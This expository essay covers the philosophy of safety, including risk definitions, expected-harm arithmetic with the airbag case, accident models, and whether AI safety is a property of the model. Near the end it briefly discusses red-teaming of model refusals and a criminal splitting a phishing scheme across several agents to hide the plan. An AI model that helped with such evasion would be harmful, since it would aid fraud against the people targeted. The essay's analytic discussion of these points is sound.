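# The philosophy of safety: what safety is, how it is measured, and why safety efforts can increase risk

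## Hazards, risks and the means of reducing them

The philosophy of safety is the study of what it means for a machine or an activity to be safe, how much safety is enough, and how to measure it. It draws on engineering, decision theory, economics and ethics, and much of its evidence comes from traffic, medicine, aviation and nuclear power. Researchers have since asked the same questions about artificial intelligence. A safety measure is anything people use to lower expected harm, such as a device, a rule, a test, a training method or a delay. Much of the subject concerns measures that lower expected harm less than their makers hoped, or raise it.

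Air bags in American cars had saved an estimated 16,905 drivers and passengers aged 13 or older by the end of 2004. But *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* (Kahane, 2006) found that the first generation raised the death rate of front-seat children aged 12 and under in frontal crashes by 47%. Manufacturers then made the bags less forceful, and the children's risk fell by 45% with no significant loss of protection for adults.

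The case raises the general question of when an effort to reduce harm loses part of its benefit or does more harm than it prevents, and how anyone would find out. Answering it requires some vocabulary and simple arithmetic.

### The basic terms

A hazard is a state or thing that can lead to harm, such as a live wire or a bottle of bleach under the sink. The *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) gives examples ranging from explosions and toxic materials to pathogens and information, such as a message that starts a panic. Harm is physical or psychological injury or damage, and its severity is its size. An accident is an unintended event in which a hazard causes harm. The bleach could stay under the sink for twenty years without causing one. Protection against deliberate attack is usually called security, though some people use "safety" for protection against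 both accidents and attacks.

"Risk" is a harder word, because specialists and everyone else use it for several different things. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson separates five senses and illustrates all of them with smoking. In Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, they are:

- an unwanted event that may or may not occur (lung cancer is one of the risks smokers run);
- the cause of such an event (smoking is itself a health risk);
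- the probability of such an event (the risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life may be as high as 50%);
- the statistical expectation value of such events, meaning their probability multiplied by a measure of how bad they are (the total risk from smoking is larger than that from any other cause that risk analysts have studied);
- the fact that someone decides with known probabilities (a person choosing whether to smoke decides "under risk", since the odds of the various diseases are well known).

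From here on, "risk" has the narrow engineering sense of the probability of a harm combined with its severity, in the simplest case by multiplying the two to get an expected loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), this usage entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study, an influential 1975 report, and some analysts now regard it as the only correct one. However, Aven and colleagues caution that an expected loss can be informative for large populations and for individual risk, but not otherwise. For example, a road that kills one person every year and a dam that has a one in a thousand chance each year of killing a thousand people have the same expected toll, but few people would consider them the same problem.

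Uncertainty, finally, is how poorly supported the estimates of probability and severity are. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) compares a gambler at the roulette table, who knows the odds, with someone choosing between two dinner parties, who doesn't know them and may not even know what could happen at either party. He argues that nearly all real decisions are more like the choice between dinner parties. An engineer may have a failure rate based on decades of records for an old type of valve, but only an expert's guess for a new type. Two designs can therefore have the same estimated risk even though one estimate is much less reliable, and some philosophers count that difference as part of what "safe" means.

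### How societies pursue safety

The most direct way to reduce a risk is to change the design of the thing itself so that it does less harm. The redesign of the air bag is an example.

Rules and inspection are the next means of reducing risk. A government sets a minimum standard, and inspectors or test laboratories check that products and workplaces meet it. A standard also shapes what manufacturers build, sometimes in ways its drafters did not foresee. Belt use in the United States was below 15% in the early 1980s, so the federal crash test required an air bag to protect an unbelted dummy in a 30-mile-an-hour impact with a rigid barrier. Kahane explains that to pass, a bag had to fill very quickly with enough gas to stop a large unbelted adult, and that some designs therefore produced a dangerous force in the first two or three inches of the bag's path. Children who slid forward while the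 driver braked were often that close to the bag. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had to relax the test in 1997 before gentler bags could reach the market quickly.

Liability gives a manufacturer a reason to prevent injuries, because a court can make it pay for those its product causes. Insurance spreads the loss over many people, and an insurer can charge careless clients more or refuse to cover a warehouse without sprinklers. Liability depends on the victim showing who did the harm, which is often impossible. Hansson imagines a chemical that raises the rate of leukaemia among a thousand exposed people from 1.0% to 1.5%. About fifteen of them fall ill, of whom about ten would have fallen ill anyway. Nobody can tell which ten, so none of the fifteen could prove a case on those figures alone.

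Training ranges from simulator hours for pilots to a poster in a clinic. In the air bag case, it meant persuading parents to put children in the back seat. According to a National Safety Council official quoted in NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*, 78% of parents in 1996 thought children aged eight or under could safely ride in front of a passenger air bag, but only 18% thought so by 2002. These are survey answers, but the death counts given below also fell.

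### Four principles of safe design

Engineers in different industries have developed much the same safety practices under different names. Hansson identifies four that he considers to be in general use.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of containing it. For example, a chemical plant can replace a flammable solvent with one that cannot burn, and a household can replace wax candles with battery-powered ones. This is better than relying on a fire extinguisher because any flammable material left in the room can still catch fire through a chain of events that nobody foresaw.

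A safety factor expresses a structure's reserve of strength as a number. Engineers who apply a safety factor of 2 to a bridge design it to bear twice the heaviest load they expect it to carry. The reserve covers heavier loads and weaker materials than they expected, as well as mistakes in their theory or calculations.

Negative feedback means that the system shuts itself down when a part fails or the operator loses control. The safety valve on a steam boiler opens when the pressure climbs too high, and the dead man's handle stops a train if the driver falls asleep. Many lawnmowers have a similar handle that stops the blade when the operator lets go.

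Multiple independent safety barriers are successive safeguards, each meant to work if the ones before it fail. A household with a small child and a garden pool might have a fence, a latch out of the child's reach, an adult watching, and someone who knows how to resuscitate. Making the barriers independent is hard because one cause can defeat several at once. During a party, for example, the gate might be propped open and every adult distracted.

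The pool also shows the difference between prevention and mitigation. The fence, the latch and the watching adult prevent an accident, while resuscitation limits the harm after one. In a car, good brakes prevent crashes, and seat belts and air bags reduce the injuries when a crash happens. Designers are tempted to neglect mitigation when prevention succeeds. The *Titanic* had sixteen watertight compartments and could stay afloat with four of them flooded. Because people believed the ship was unsinkable, it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board, and some 1,500 people died.

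### Expected harm, offset and backfire

Prevention and mitigation act on different terms of one simple product:

**expected harm = exposure × chance of an accident per unit of exposure × harm per accident**

Exposure is how much of the activity takes place: trips, flights, operations, hours of work. Prevention lowers the chance of an accident, and mitigation lowers the harm per accident. (The glossary by Aven and colleagues has a close relative of this formula, which starts from the probability that the hazard occurs at all.)

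Suppose people make a million trips a year, with one fatal accident per 100,000 trips and one death in each accident. The expected harm is 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 1, or ten deaths a year. If a new device halves the chance of a fatal accident and nothing else changes, expected deaths fall to five. But if people travel more because trips are safer, some of that reduction is lost. At 1.2 million trips a year, expected deaths are six. At two million, they are back to ten, although each trip is still half as risky as before.

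If a device halves the chance of harm, exposure has to double before the benefit is lost. In general, a measure that cuts the chance by a fraction *r* loses all its benefit when exposure has grown by *r*/(1 − *r*). Exposure needs to grow by only 11% to cancel a 10% cut, but it must reach ten times its original level to cancel a 90% cut. Weak measures are therefore much easier to cancel than strong ones, which matters when judging claims that people "always" use up their safety gains.

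An offset is the share of a measure's expected benefit that its side effects cancel. With 1.2 million trips, the device saves four lives instead of the expected five, an offset of 20%. A measure backfires when total expected harm is higher with it than without it, which means the offset is above 100%. In the example, this happens above two million trips; at 2.5 million, there are 12.5 expected deaths. A measure with an offset, or even one that backfires, is not necessarily a mistake, because people presumably benefit from the extra trips, and a full assessment would have to count that benefit as well as the deaths.

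Whether a safety device is judged to reduce risk also depends on whose harm is counted. NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) lists 296 confirmed deaths from air bags up to January 2009, compared with an estimated 28,244 lives saved. The deaths offset about 1% of the lives saved, perhaps somewhat more, because investigators looked for deaths in crashes that people would otherwise have survived, not for every injury an air bag made worse. NHTSA's November 1996 figures for front passengers alone were less favorable, at 164 saved and 32 killed.

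Passenger air bags increased the risk of death for small children, which a single figure for all passengers would have hidden. Kahane compared front-seat children with the drivers of the same cars. All the drivers had air bags but only some of the children did, so the comparison largely controlled for crash severity. Without a passenger bag, 270 children died for every 297 drivers; with one, 348 children died for every 261 drivers. The ratio of child to driver deaths was 47% higher with the bag (95% confidence interval 17% to 85%). The bag more than tripled the risk for infants, more than doubled it for children aged one to five, and roughly halved it for those aged eleven and twelve.

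The later fall in deaths also followed the formula. In cars with first-generation bags, air bags killed about 887 children per billion vehicle-years in low- and moderate-speed crashes from 1990 to 1997, and 353 from 1998 to 2003. The bags in those cars were the same, but parents had moved children to the back seat, or at least belted them and slid the front seat back. In the same later years, the rate was 62 in cars certified under the relaxed crash test, most of which had redesigned bags. The parents' precautions cut the rate by 60%, and the change in cars cut the remaining rate by 83%. Because the terms multiply, the two together cut it by 93%.

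### Where side effects enter

More exposure, as in the example of the trips, raises the first term, and less care raises the second. Hansson mentions drivers who went faster or braked later once their cars had better brakes. If travellers with the new device take a little less care, so that the chance of an accident is one in 150,000 instead of one in 200,000, a million trips lead to 6.7 deaths instead of five. These side effects compound, just as benefits do. Less care alone would offset a third of the gain and 20% more trips alone would offset a fifth, but together they would lead to eight deaths and offset 60%.

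A new path to failure makes possible an accident that could not have happened before. Air bags, for example, introduced the risk of a child being killed by the bag itself. If the device in the example malfunctions and kills one traveller per million trips, that death is in addition to the other five.

Two more side effects are easy to miss because they fall outside the sum when an analyst applies it to one activity in one year. First, harm can move elsewhere. A factory that blows its fumes out of the workshop protects its workers but exposes its neighbours. Second, a measure can bring larger harm later. If the device saves five lives this year but also creates a one-in-fifty chance of an accident ten years on that kills 500 people, the expected number of deaths from that accident is ten. The measure has backfired, even though it will look like a success in every annual report until then.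 A full account has to add up the product for every hazard, group of people and year that the measure affects. In practice nobody can do this completely, and much of the disagreement about particular safety measures is about what to leave out.

### Terms from artificial intelligence

The same accounting applies to AI systems. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules written by a programmer. It takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as an answer. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a code shell (a window for typing commands to a computer). An agent can cause harm directly, for example by deleting files, whereas a wrong answer causes harm only if somebody acts on it.

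An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. The developer or an outsider may run it before or after release. It is roughly like a crash test, and it too can miss dangers that appear only in real use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, engineers tested air bags with dummies of many sizes, including ones representing infants and pregnant women, but the bags still injured people in ways that only real accidents revealed. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general AI models.

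For an agent, exposure might be the number of tasks it carries out in a year, and an accident might be a task in which it destroys a customer's data. Network access that the agent does not need is a hazard, and removing it is inherently safe design. Asking a person to approve each risky command is a barrier, and keeping backups is mitigation.

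## What it means to call something safe

Someone who asks whether a lift is safe wants a yes or no, but a calculation of expected harm gives a number. Philosophers disagree about how to get from that number to an answer, and about whether it covers everything the person was asking about.

### Absolute and relative safety

On an absolute reading, a thing is safe only if it does no harm. The American engineer Nancy Leveson, as quoted by Ladkin, defines safety as "freedom from accidents or losses" and says that people have to specify what counts as a loss, for example deaths, money or damage to the environment. On a relative reading, a thing is safe if its risk is low enough. The International Civil Aviation Organization, as quoted by the Swedish transport agency Transportstyrelsen, defines aviation safety as a state in which the risks are "reduced and controlled to an acceptable level". The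 United States Supreme Court also used the relative reading when it held that "safe" does not mean "risk free".

Taken strictly, the absolute sense leaves almost nothing to call safe, since people die falling down their own stairs. It also makes safety depend on luck. A driver with bald tyres who gets home through a storm has had a journey free from accidents, but few people would call it a safe journey. (They might still say that he got home safely, so English seems to have both senses.)

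Low risk is different from acceptable risk. An experimental operation that kills one patient in three is not safe, but a patient who would otherwise die within weeks may sensibly agree to it. What the patient stands to gain can make the risk acceptable, but it doesn't make the operation any safer.

Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2016), in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, examined how people use these words outside specialist writing. They found that "safe", "secure" and "risky" often appear in the comparative, as in "safer than", which they take as evidence against an all-or-nothing reading. They also found that the words rarely have numerical meanings in everyday language, although most specialists define risk as a quantity.

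The evidence from comparatives is weaker than it looks, because "full" and "straight" also have ordinary comparatives, even though a full glass is one that can take no more water. But the finding suggests that people can rank things by safety without first agreeing on where "safe" begins. A ranking is enough for many practical questions, such as which of two ladders to climb.

### Objective and subjective safety

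Another distinction is about what makes a claim about safety true. Safety is objective if it depends on the condition of the thing itself, such as rust in a lift cable, regardless of what anybody believes, and subjective if it depends on somebody's beliefs or expectations.

Gottschalk-Mazouz (2019), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk and Uncertainty*, points out that politicians who call a nuclear power station safe cannot literally mean that nothing can go wrong. He suggests that the useful notion is "practical safety". Something is practically safe when any possible harm is so unlikely or so small that it makes no difference to anyone's choices. People can misjudge whether something is safe in this sense. A family may live below a cracked dam for years without worrying, and a nervous passenger may be afraid throughout a flight that was never in danger.

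*Analysing Safety* (Möller, 2005) argues that strictly objective safety is unattainable because every evaluation of risk is an estimate made with incomplete knowledge. It proposes an "intersubjective" concept of safety that comes as close to objectivity as people can get. In practice, that means relying on the best judgement experts can reach together.

The argument seems to move too quickly from what people can know about a dam to what its safety is. Nobody knows exactly how many fish are in the lake behind the dam either, but there is still an exact number. Möller's conclusion is more convincing if a lack of knowledge is itself part of what makes something unsafe. In that case, a dam could become safer when engineers inspected it and found nothing wrong, even though the dam itself had not changed. The main disagreement between those who equate safety with low risk and those who don't is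 whether to accept this odd result.

### The view that safety is low risk

The simplest theory of safety can be set out as an argument:

1. Safety is the antonym of risk: one thing is safer than another exactly when it is less risky.
2. The size of a risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity.
3. So, of two things, the safer is the one with the lower expected harm.
4. Some level of expected harm is low enough to count as safe.
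5. So a thing is safe exactly when its expected harm is at or below that level.

Premise 1 fits most ordinary speech, though it sounds strange when both risks are high. Someone exposed to plague and cholera would hardly claim to be "safe" from either, even if cholera was slightly less likely. This is a weak objection, because one thing can be safer than another without being safe, just as one short man can be taller than another. Premise 4 is that a threshold exists, and it doesn't specify where.

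The main support for premise 2 is the law of large numbers. If a new treatment lowers a country's expected heart attack deaths from 400,000 to 300,000 a year, the actual number will probably fall by about the same amount. Over many such decisions, always choosing the option with the lowest expected harm should lead to the fewest deaths.

The support is weaker when there is only one decision. Möller imagines a choice between two medicines. Medicine A has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people, and medicine B has a 50% chance of killing thirty. Otherwise, neither kills anyone. The expected number of deaths is ten with A and fifteen with B, so premise 2 makes A the safer choice. Many people would still call B safer, because it cannot kill more than thirty. They may be wrong to accept five more expected deaths to rule out an unlikely disaster, but they don't seem to be misusing the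 word "safe".

### Two bridges

In *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (2006), Möller, Hansson and Peterson object to premise 1. They argue that if risk means expected harm, two things can carry the same risk but differ in safety because people know much more about one than the other. On their account, a thing becomes less safe as the severity of the possible harm, its probability, or the epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge) increases.

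A town has to choose between two bridge designs, and its engineers estimate that each would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapsing in any year. A thousand bridges of the old type were built fifty years ago, and five have since collapsed. That is five collapses in about 50,000 bridge-years, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 in 31,000 to 1 in 4,300 for the annual chance of collapse. Nobody has yet built a bridge of the new type, so its estimate comes from a computer model and the engineers' judgement. If safety means only low risk, the two designs are equally safe, but Möller, Hansson and Peterson would call the old type safer because its estimate is less uncertain.

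A defender of the low-risk view can answer that the estimate should already include the doubt. The engineers might be 99% sure that the new bridge's annual chance of collapse is 1 in 20,000, but see a 1% chance that a hidden flaw makes it 1 in 200. The average is almost exactly 1 in 10,000, which matches the other bridge. Someone who plans to cross once therefore has no reason to prefer either bridge, and treating the doubt as a further reason to avoid the new one would count it twice.

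The same answer works against another of Möller's examples. A traveller comes to an old wooden bridge, and local villagers say that such bridges break less than one time in ten thousand. A team of scientists carefully inspects another bridge and puts its chance of breaking at one in five thousand. It seems reasonable to feel safer on the second bridge, although its stated probability is higher. But a sensible traveller would not fully trust the villagers' number. If there is even a 1% chance that they are badly wrong and the true figure is one in ten, the traveller's own estimate for the first bridge should be about one in 900, so the low-risk view also favours the second bridge.

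Still, the average risk leaves out a difference that matters when the decision covers more than a single crossing. If the country builds a thousand bridges, it should expect 0.1 collapses a year with either design. With the old design, that means roughly one collapse every ten years. With the new design, there is a 99% chance of one collapse every twenty years and a 1% chance of five collapses every year, all because of the same flaw. Testing is also worth more for the new design, because a test that reliably revealed the flaw before construction would let the engineers correct it and halve the expected risk. Another test of the old design would change little. The country would therefore be wise to build one or two of the new bridges and watch them for a while before ordering the rest.

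These differences between designs with the same expected harm per bridge are real, but they don't prove that uncertainty is something beyond probability. A Bayesian, who holds that a rational person can put a probability on every possibility, can derive all of these differences from the figures of 99% and 1%. The averaged figure alone isn't enough for a Bayesian to choose well.

The deeper disagreement is about whether engineers always have grounds for numbers like 99% and 1%. They may know only that the annual chance is between one in a million and one in a hundred. Some decision theorists would then work with the whole range. A planner who goes by the worst figure in the range will choose the old bridge, but one who uses a best guess may not.

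Engineering practice gives some support for treating uncertainty separately from risk. Möller (2006), in *Safety and decision-making*, argues that several common engineering principles make full sense only if safety includes reducing uncertainty as well as risk. Hansson likewise holds that designers use these principles partly to guard against hazards to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. A safety factor, for example, partly guards against calculation errors, whose probability engineers usually don't know.

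Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, would keep premise 1 and give up premise 2. His *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles* lists among the myths about risk that it equals expected value and that probabilities can express it. If the definition of risk includes uncertainty about the consequences, the well-known bridge is both safer and less risky, and safety is again the antonym of risk. The glossary that Aven and colleagues wrote for the Society for Risk Analysis defines safety as the antonym of risk.

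The dispute between Aven and his three opponents is largely verbal. Both sides think the old bridge is safer, and for the same reason, but they use different terms for that reason. They also both disagree with anyone who compares the bridges by a single number, and that disagreement is more than verbal because it affects how many bridges to build and how much to spend on tests. The choice of words can also affect decisions, since an agency required by law to minimise risk may choose differently depending on which definition its analysts learned.

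### Dangers that could easily have come about

In *Risk*, Pritchard (2015) makes the more radical proposal to stop measuring risk by probability. His account is modal, meaning that it concerns what is possible or necessary. The risk of an event depends on how much about the actual world would have to change for the event to happen. Philosophers describe the alternatives as possible worlds, which are "close" if they differ little from the actual one. An example in The Philosophers' Magazine is a worn-out car that is always on the brink of breaking down. Only one worn part has to fail, so a breakdown could easily happen.

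Pritchard's best-known case is a bomb that a villain has hidden in a crowded area and wired to the next national lottery draw. It will explode if a certain set of numbers comes up, which has odds of fourteen million to one. Pritchard compares it with a second bomb that has the same odds but explodes only after a series of outlandish events, such as the weakest horse in a major race winning by an enormous distance. He thinks people rightly see the lottery bomb as more dangerous, because it would go off if a few balls settled differently, while the second bomb would require much larger departures from the normal course of events.

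The account also suggests why engineers add backups. A nuclear power station with one extremely reliable safety system may still be one small event away from disaster. With a second system, more has to go wrong, so disaster is further away as well as less likely.

The main objection is that nobody could use this notion of risk to make a decision. Smith (2023), in *An objection to the modal account of risk*, considers someone who is about to drill into a wall that may contain asbestos. No possible world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself, so if the wall contains asbestos, the modal risk is as high as it can be. The risk can therefore be low only if the wall contains no asbestos. This means that they can reasonably conclude that the risk is low only if they can also conclude that the wall contains no asbestos, in which case they no longer need a judgement about risk.

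Pritchard replies that the actual level of risk can differ from a reasonable assessment of it based on limited information. Smith grants the distinction but denies that it helps, because people need to be able to judge that a risk is low while admitting that the bad outcome may in fact occur. This seems right, since bad outcomes sometimes occur even when people correctly judged the risk to be low.

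The lottery bomb also creates a problem for the modal account of risk. As *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* observes, each outcome of a fair lottery is equally close to the actual world, however many tickets there are. A bomb set to explode on one result out of a hundred would therefore carry the same modal risk as one set to explode on one result out of fourteen million. But a bomb squad with time to defuse only one of them should choose the first, because it is far more likely to explode.

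In *Varieties of Risk*, Ebert (2026) also finds the modal conception ill-suited to the roles a notion of risk has to play. He compares it with the probabilistic conception and with a "normalcy" conception, on which an event is riskier the more normal its occurrence would be. The modal account may still describe part of how people perceive danger. And when the probabilities are little better than guesses, it is sensible to check how many separate things would have to go wrong.

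### Safety as a thick concept

Both the probabilistic and the modal accounts treat the size of a risk as a factual matter. Möller argues that it is partly a matter of values, because safety is a thick concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates. Calling an act cruel, for example, both describes and condemns it. "Good" evaluates but describes very little, and "water" describes without evaluating. The *Final Report Summary* of Möller's project on the philosophy of risk, published by CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, groups risk and safety with cruelty, courage and kindness.

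Möller claims that values already affect the answer to which of two things is safer, which goes further than saying that people want to be safe. Body mass index differs from safety in this respect, because a formula settles which of two people has the higher index, and doctors can argue afterwards about what level is unhealthy. Möller names three ways in which values affect comparisons of safety.

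Epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what people don't know, has no agreed measure. How much weight to give a poorly grounded estimate depends partly on how bad it would be if the estimate were too high or too low.

Another question is how harm is distributed. Cable barriers stop cars from running off the road, but they can be deadly to motorcyclists who would otherwise only have left the road. Because cars greatly outnumber motorcycles, the barriers reduce total expected harm. By 2013, Norway had forbidden them while Sweden was installing more. The two countries could agree on every casualty figure and still disagree about whether the barriers make a road safer. The same question applies to the first air bags, which saved many adults but raised the death rate of children.

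The last aspect, which Möller calls border normativity, concerns which harms count at all. If a large share of single-car crashes were suicides, including them in the statistics would make driving look more dangerous compared with flying. A suicide may cause the same physical damage as an accident, so leaving suicides out is a judgement about what road safety is meant to protect people from.

A government could try to make safety a matter of measurement by writing all these choices into a formula, with a weight for uncertainty, a limit on the risk to any one person and a list of excluded events. Möller doubts that any purely descriptive formula could pick out the right cases. Even if one could, it would still contain the government's values, and people could reasonably ask who chose them.

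Calling something safe involves a value judgment, but it is also a claim about facts. CORDIS reports the conclusion that the evaluative aspects of risk do not undermine its objective ones. Once a country has decided that motorcyclists' deaths count, whether the cables kill them is a question of fact.

### Whether the concept is consistent

Hansson's *Safety Is an Inherently Inconsistent Concept* (2012) goes further than Möller. People ordinarily expect a safe thing to do no harm, but they also call lifts and airliners safe while knowing that these occasionally kill people. Taken literally, these beliefs contradict one another. Similarly, people treat the safety of a dam as a fact that nobody's opinion can change, but they also want an inspector to be able to certify the dam as safe with the information available at the time.

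One reply is that the standard for applying many useful words depends on context. A snooker table is flat enough for snooker but not for grinding a telescope mirror, and nobody concludes that flatness is an inconsistent concept. Similarly, "safe" can mean safe enough for a certain use, as far as competent people can tell at the time, and a speaker can avoid contradiction by saying so.

This reply seems enough to defend the concept, but it doesn't prevent misunderstandings. A manufacturer may call a heater safe because it meets the legal limit, while the buyer takes this to mean it won't start a fire. Both notions of safety are consistent, but the buyer may still leave the heater too close to the curtains.

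### Technologies without a track record

Advanced AI resembles the new bridge more than the old one. A developer can count how often an agent deletes the wrong file, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so a low estimate rests mostly on judgement. For both Möller and Aven, this lack of knowledge counts against calling the system safe, and it means that a developer can make the system safer by learning more about it as well as by changing it. Many copies of one model can also run at once with the same flaw, like a thousand bridges of an untried design. The modal account is especially unhelpful here. *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* points out that a radically transformed world is by definition far from the actual one, so the account would class even an existential catastrophe from AI as a low risk, whatever the evidence. Gottschalk-Mazouz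 gives self-enhancing AI as an example of a "meta-risk", an event that could change the conditions on which other risk assessments depend. For instance, a risk estimate for a power grid might assume that only people operate it, and engineers would have to redo the estimate if that stopped being true.

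## Why reliable parts do not make a safe system

A machine made of dependable parts can still be unsafe. The first air bags, for example, inflated as their makers intended and still killed children. It can be easy to mistake reliable parts for a safe machine because engineers can test a part much more easily than a whole system.

### Safety, reliability and security

Something is reliable if it does what its specification requires. *CSCI 441*, Fort Hays State University's course notes on software engineering, distinguishes this from safety, which means that a system cannot cause damage, whether or not it meets its specification. The first air bags were reliable but unsafe, because their specification called for more force than was safe for a child. A lift that refuses to move whenever its door sensor gives a doubtful reading is unreliable but safe, because people have to take the stairs several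 times a week but nobody falls down the shaft. A technician who set the lift to ignore doubtful readings would make it more reliable and less safe.

The course notes call reliability essential for safety, while Leveson writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient". Which view is right seems to depend on whether the system can stop without hurting anyone. A lift can stop at a floor and let everyone out, but an aircraft's engines have to keep working over the Atlantic because it has nowhere to stop.

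MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson* explains why engineers came to treat reliability and safety as the same thing. They could test older electromechanical machines exhaustively and remove the design errors before anyone used them, which left failing parts and operator errors as the main causes of accidents. Engineers cannot exhaustively test a system with a lot of software, and accidents increasingly come from interactions between parts that all meet their requirements. Suppose a factory has ten accidents a year, two because a part fails and eight because working parts interact badly. Halving every part's chance of failing would prevent only one of the ten.

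Security, or protection against deliberate attack, can conflict with safety, as when a shop locks its fire exit to keep thieves out. Security risks also have to be calculated differently. Suppose a door has three locks of the same make, and each jams open at random one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three will fail on the same day about once in 2,700 years. But a burglar who can pick one of the locks can open all three in one evening.

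### Three models of how accidents arise

Suppose a worker at a nuclear plant pours a uranium solution from a tall, narrow vessel into a wide one. The narrow vessel lets enough neutrons escape to prevent a chain reaction, but the wide one doesn't, and the worker receives a fatal dose of radiation. What the plant should change depends partly on how its engineers think accidents happen.

The simplest model of an accident is a chain of events. The label had worn off, so the worker took the wrong vessel, so the reaction started. An engineer who thinks this way looks for a link to break, and might order better labels or more training. However, somebody has to decide where the chain begins. It is easy to stop at the worker, whose mistake came last and is the most visible, though an investigator could just as well go back to the manager who bought the wide vessels. The British psychologist James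 Reason called the habit of stopping at the worker the "person approach". *Human error* (Reason, 2000) describes it as concentrating on the errors and violations of people on the front line, such as nurses and surgeons.

Reason's Swiss cheese model treats a system's defences as slices of cheese. Each slice has holes that keep opening, closing and moving, and an accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues describe four levels at which defences can fail. In the uranium example, the unsafe act is using the wrong vessel, and a precondition for it might be that the worker was exhausted. At the next two levels, the supervisor may have skipped a check and the company may have cut staff. Reason calls failures at the first level "active" and those at higher levels "latent", because latent failures can exist for years before an accident. An engineer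 using the model looks for holes at every level and adds defences, instead of only giving the worker more training.

*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the model's development over about ten years, during which Reason drew directly on John Wreathall's ideas. The model has since attracted many critics. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) counts it among older models that assume failures are random. This criticism applies better to the picture than to Reason's own account, in which a latent failure such as a staff cut can open holes in training, supervision and maintenance at once. But the picture encourages people to count the slices and multiply their failure rates, as in the example of the three locks.

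Leveson's model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats an accident as a loss of control over the system as a whole. Analysts begin by listing the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, from the worker up to the managers and the regulator, and what feedback each controller receives. Finally, they search the diagram for ways the system could enter a hazardous state. At the nuclear plant, they might notice that a supervisor can order a transfer without knowing which vessel the worker will use. Everyone may have followed the procedure and all the equipment may have worked, but nobody controlled the shape of the liquid.

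One remedy is to give the supervisor the missing information, but the preferred remedy in STAMP is inherently safe design. Understanding Society's *System safety* (2018) similarly contrasts training people at nuclear plants to follow protocols with storing radioactive solutions in containers that physically cannot come close together. If the plant had only narrow vessels, the worker could pick up any of them by mistake and nothing would happen.

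Surfing Complexity's *Safe by design* (2020) describes Leveson as holding that accidents are invariably the result of design errors. This is a useful attitude for a designer, but it is very hard to refute as a theory, because after any accident somebody can think of a design that would have prevented it. Leveson and the sociologist Charles Perrow also disagree about whether adding controls helps. Perrow argued that controls make a complex system more complex. Kroll and colleagues follow Leveson, who answers that controls can help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system and keep checking them against it. They also warn that the analysis holds only for what is in the diagram of the system, and that a very detailed diagram makes this easier to forget.

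### Learning from work that goes right

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, thinks the field spends too much time on accidents. He calls the usual approach Safety-I and proposes to supplement it with Safety-II, the study of why work usually goes well. Nurses and plant workers constantly adapt to missing equipment, unclear instructions and a lack of time. Hollnagel thinks these adaptations explain most successes as well as the occasional failure. If a ward gives ten thousand correct doses for every wrong one, an investigator who studies only the wrong doses learns little about how the nurses got the rest right.

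Leveson (2020) objects in *Safety III* that what Hollnagel calls Safety-I has little or no resemblance to anything safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. She has worked in the field for 40 years and may well be right, but ordinary work could still be worth studying even if Hollnagel has misdescribed his predecessors.

A bigger problem is that a good outcome doesn't show that the method was safe. If a shortcut kills one patient in ten thousand, an observer could watch it succeed for months and conclude that it is a clever adaptation that helps keep the ward running. Organisations that come to accept small departures from the rules make the same mistake. To tell a good adaptation from a dangerous one, the observer needs to know what could go wrong, and much of that knowledge comes from accidents and hazard analysis.

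### Whether safety is a property of an AI model

Much of the work on AI safety consists of testing or changing the model itself. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and "red teams" simulate attacks to see whether the models still refuse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that such efforts can have only a limited effect, because whether an output is harmful usually depends on what somebody does with it.

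Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful file or website. The email might say that a project has an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click a link. Nothing in that text is malicious, and the criminal has no reason to show the harmful page behind the link to the model writing the email. A model that refused to write any email that could be used for phishing would also have to refuse to write ordinary business emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences have to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites.

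They make the same argument about disinformation. Even if a model never wrote anything false, a propagandist could ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards. They cite research in which true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. They originally also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the subject has consented. They now say that refusing all nude images is still worthwhile, unlike refusing all emails. This correction makes their position more plausible but less absolute than the title. Restricting a model can make sense even when it lacks the context,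 if the harmless uses this blocks have little value.

The phishing argument is also strongest when the model does only a small part of the job. An agent that finds the victims, writes the emails, builds the fake website and collects the passwords has most of the context. A criminal can hide the plan by splitting it among several agents, but then has to do more of the coordination, which is part of the work the agent was supposed to save.

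### Lessons from earlier disasters

Kroll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by studying disasters. They argue that accuracy, bias scores and alignment benchmarks all measure a component. A good score is necessary for responsible design, but it doesn't establish that the system using the component is safe.

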